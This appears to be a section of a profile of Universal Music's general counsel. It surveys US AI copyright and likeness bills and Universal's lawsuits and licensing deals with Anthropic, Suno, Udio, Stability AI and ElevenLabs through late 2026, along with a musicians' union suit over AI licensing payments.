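A federal right of publicity has come closest to becoming law. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons and other colleagues introduced a revised NO FAKES Act in May 2026 (Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). It would give people a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, with exemptions for uses such as parody and news. It would also protect labels that have contracts with artists (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), so Universal could benefit directly. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill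 on 18 June. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove deepfakes could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work, and the technology trade group NetChoice argued that this would encourage them to delete lawful material. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (*Tell Congress*, 2026) similarly called the bill another layer of internet censorship. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected on free speech grounds (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill has not become law.

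The TRAIN Act is the closest match to his request for training records. Senators reintroduced it in July 2025 with support from the RIAA, according to Senator Peter Welch's office (2025), and a House version followed in January 2026. The bill would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first suing for infringement, according to LexBlog. Owners would have to keep the records confidential, so the bill offers less than the open disclosure Harleston wanted. PolicyRisk listed only three House cosponsors and no recorded votes by late July 2026. Federal law still does not require developers to show owners their training records.

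Congress has not passed a general requirement to label AI-generated content either. When Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act, he said the only major AI law of the current Congress was his own. That law makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. California passed a law in 2024 requiring large AI providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate, but whether a song is labeled as AI-generated can still depend on the state or on the policy of the service that carries it.

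## Universal's AI lawsuits and licences since 2023, and his part in them

Without a new federal law, Universal has used lawsuits and licences to try to make AI companies get permission and pay for its music. Three executives share the work. According to Universal Music Group's company page in May 2026, Harleston oversees contracts and litigation, Michael Nash oversees digital business development and Will Tanous oversees public policy. The page lists government relations under both Harleston and Tanous, so either could be responsible for lobbying on AI.

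For an AI licence, Nash's staff probably develop the deal and Harleston's lawyers write the contract. Harleston is more clearly responsible for lawsuits, including those that Universal's publishing company brings. Universal Music Publishing Group (2018) announced that its chief counsel, David Kokakis, would report to both Harleston and its chief operating officer.

Harleston has said little in public about AI since his testimony and written replies to senators in 2023. Press accounts of the disputes mostly quote court filings, and Grainge spoke for Universal when it announced its licence with ElevenLabs. Harleston very likely approved the major lawsuits, since overseeing litigation is his job, but the press accounts don't show which decisions he made himself.

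### The publishers' lawsuits against Anthropic

In October 2023, three months after the Senate hearing, Universal's publishing company and two others, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. They said Anthropic had infringed copyright by training Claude on the lyrics of about 500 songs, and again when Claude reproduced those lyrics for users. The case began in Nashville but later moved to a federal court in California, under Judge Eumi Lee.

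In March 2025 Lee refused to restrict Anthropic's use of the lyrics while the case continued. The publishers had argued that unlicensed training was damaging their market for licences. Lee replied that they were asking her to define such a market while fair use "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025). The publishers' argument was partly circular, because a publisher loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence.

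Lee was more receptive that October, when she let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible for lyrics its users generate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. In March 2026 the publishers asked her to decide the main questions without a trial. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, puts the number of songs at 499 in *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic made its own request in April, arguing that training on the lyrics, along with billions of other copyrighted works, was fair use and that its users caused any infringing output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Harleston had told senators that a user whose prompt produced protected material should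 not automatically be liable.

The RIAA and SoundExchange joined a brief supporting the publishers, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Harleston was on both boards in 2021, but that does not show he was involved in the brief.

Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 and appeared open to treating training on lyrics as fair use. She suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might also qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often press both sides at hearings, so neither remark reliably predicts her decision, which is still pending.

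The same publishers sued Anthropic again in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, seeking more than $3 billion. That is roughly $150,000 per work, the most a US court can award for wilful infringement. This time the publishers also accused Anthropic of torrenting pirated books, which means downloading them from other users' computers.

A ruling in another case had made that accusation valuable. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but he let the authors who had sued continue toward trial over pirated copies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Anthropic then agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion. A copyright owner could therefore lose the argument about training and still win a large settlement over how the developer obtained its copies.

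On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed claims in the publishers' second suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The suit probably survives, because Anthropic had not asked the judge to dismiss the torrenting claim against the company. In August, Amodei had challenged the direct torrenting claim against him, while Anthropic had challenged only the claims about Claude's output and the removal of copyright information, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026).

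### Suno and Udio

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Both services generate whole songs, including vocals, from a written description. Copyright in a recording doesn't prevent imitations, so the labels focused on the copies the developers made before training.

Suno has admitted much of the copying. It said in a court filing that it trained its models on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" it could reach on the open internet (quoted in Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The main dispute is whether the copying was fair use.

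Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 but is still suing Suno. Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal's licensing talks with Suno had stalled. Warner settled with both companies in November 2025, and Sony is still suing both.

In September 2025, weeks after Anthropic's settlement with the authors, Universal and Sony asked to add a claim that Suno had taken recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping. Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed it on 18 August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The labels rely on section 1201, which prohibits bypassing technical locks. Harleston had applied that law to stream-ripping in his Senate testimony, and this is the closest match between an argument he made there and one his company later made in court. The labels still have to show that YouTube's technology controls access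 to the music. If they can, they may win on this claim even if the training was fair use.

Saylor refused their other request, to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case. He said they belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), so on 18 September the labels filed one in the same court over 60,202 recordings. If the court counts every recording separately and finds that Suno infringed all of them wilfully, damages could reach at most about $9 billion, compared with $84 million for the original 560. The new suit also covers Suno's latest models, v6. Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train these models on unlicensed music.

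On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge decides fair use in the first (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). That decision could take a while, since ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported in March 2026 that the summary judgment date in the first case had moved to 8 January 2027 after several extensions. A pause would postpone the larger threat of damages, which gives Universal much of its bargaining power.

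### The Thomson Reuters ruling and its reach

In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to support Universal's side of the fair use argument. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used Westlaw's summaries of court decisions to build a rival search tool. The court upheld trial judge Stephanos Bibas's February 2025 decision to reject Ross's fair use defence. The RIAA and the music publishers' trade association had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters.

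The ruling is narrower than the music industry might like. Ross's tool answered questions by finding existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, and Bibas had noted that his decision did not concern generative AI. The appeals court's decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while Universal's cases are in Massachusetts and California. The court's reasoning was still under seal on 30 September, so it was not yet clear how much the decision depended on Ross being a direct competitor.

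Suno's songs compete with Universal's recordings for listeners, as Ross's tool competed with Westlaw for lawyers. Fair use is harder to judge when a new song copies nothing recognisable but, along with thousands of others, draws listeners away from human musicians. Judges have disagreed on whether this "market dilution" counts against fair use. Alsup rejected a similar argument about books. Days later another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence, but he thought dilution could defeat fair use in many other cases.

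Some evidence of dilution in music is now available. The streaming service Deezer said in July 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. But the number of uploads is a poor measure of harm, because a track that nobody plays doesn't draw listeners away from other music.

At a hearing on 12 March, Suno's lawyers read into the record public remarks Nash had made on an earnings call and in London, according to the National Law Review. They were probably trying to weaken the dilution argument. Universal's lawyers called the remarks irrelevant and asked the magistrate judge not to let Suno demand more information about them. The episode gives general counsel at companies like Universal a reason to say little in public during a lawsuit.

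### Licences with Udio, Stability AI and ElevenLabs

Universal's settlement with Udio, announced on 29 October 2025, included a payment and licences for both recordings and songs. Udio agreed to build a subscription service trained on licensed music, where users could alter and share songs but not take them elsewhere. It also stopped users of its existing service from downloading what they had made. This closed design, often called a walled garden, protects Universal because the AI songs can't compete with its own on Spotify. Udio said artists could choose whether to take part and would earn money from both training and output. The companies did not publish the price or the artists' share.

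The day after the Udio settlement, Universal announced an alliance with Stability AI, whose head of public policy had disagreed with Harleston about AI training at the 2023 hearing. The companies planned to develop tools for professional musicians, with advice from artists. They did not announce a licence for Stability to train on Universal's whole catalogue, so the alliance is weaker evidence that Stability changed its position than the Udio licence is that Udio did.

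The platform planned under the ElevenLabs agreement of September 2026 will offer remixes and mashups of participating artists' tracks, as well as what Universal Music Group called "personalized vocal experiences". It is still in development and will be separate from the music generators that ElevenLabs already sells. The two companies will also develop AI audio products for musicians. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, described such agreements as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers, as happened with Udio.

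These deals meet part of the standard Harleston set in 2023, when he told senators that companies should need consent before training on any artist's work. Universal now has partners that pay for music and let artists choose whether to join, and the Udio deal undermines the claim that licensing music for a song generator is impractical. The ElevenLabs announcement does not say whether artists who stay out also keep their recordings out of the training data, or only prevent fans from remixing them. It also does not say how the companies will divide the money.

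Some musicians doubt that they will have a real choice. According to a Billboard article reproduced by the law firm MSK (2026), an international coalition of artists', songwriters' and managers' groups wrote in late June 2026 to labels and publishers making AI deals. It objected to contracts under which musicians surrender control of AI uses of their music. An artist who signs such a contract has legally consented, but may have done so years earlier as a condition of getting a record deal. Harleston's lawyers negotiate contracts of this general kind, though the article does not identify Universal's as among those the coalition objected to.

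Universal is also trying to make unlicensed AI music less rewarding. In July 2026 it joined Sony and Warner in proposing that music charts exclude AI tracks unless a human mainly created them and the AI tool was properly licensed, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Suno has a licence from Warner but not from Universal or Sony, so songs made with it could be ineligible, which would give Suno another reason to settle.

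### The session musicians' claim

The American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists in the US and Canada, sued Universal and Warner in New York in early June 2026. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union said the labels had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. The companies are Suno and Udio, but Universal's licence is with Udio.

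Session musicians usually play for a fee and don't own the recording, so copyright law gives them little say over an AI licence. The union relies instead on its labour agreement with the labels. It argues that AI training is a "new use" of a recording, for which the labels must notify the union and negotiate payment (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). Universal and Warner asked the court in August to dismiss the case, arguing that the agreement sets no rate for AI and that the union should seek one in contract talks. The union filed its opposition in September, and Judge Edgardo Ramos is reviewing the motion.

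The lack of a set rate helps the labels dispute how much they owe the musicians, but it does not prove that they owe nothing, particularly if the agreement requires the parties to negotiate a rate. The union also pointed out that the labels had accused Suno and Udio of harming human creators, then denied that some of those creators were entitled to a share of the licence money. If Ramos lets the case continue, the labels may have to show the union's lawyers the licences and identify the recordings they supplied.

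This lawsuit is the most direct challenge so far to how Universal applies its own AI principles. When senators asked Harleston about session musicians in 2023, he said that replacing them with AI was not in Universal's interest. The senators didn't ask whether the musicians should be paid when Universal licensed their old recordings for AI training. Harleston's responsibility for contracts covers both the labour agreement and the licence, but neither report on the lawsuit names him.

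### His current post

Harleston still appears to be general counsel and executive vice president of business and legal affairs. Universal's company page listed him in both roles, and as a member of the executive management board, in May 2026. The UCLA School of Music's page for its dean's advisory board, on which he sits, gave the same titles in August. Universal does not appear to have announced his departure or a successor since then.
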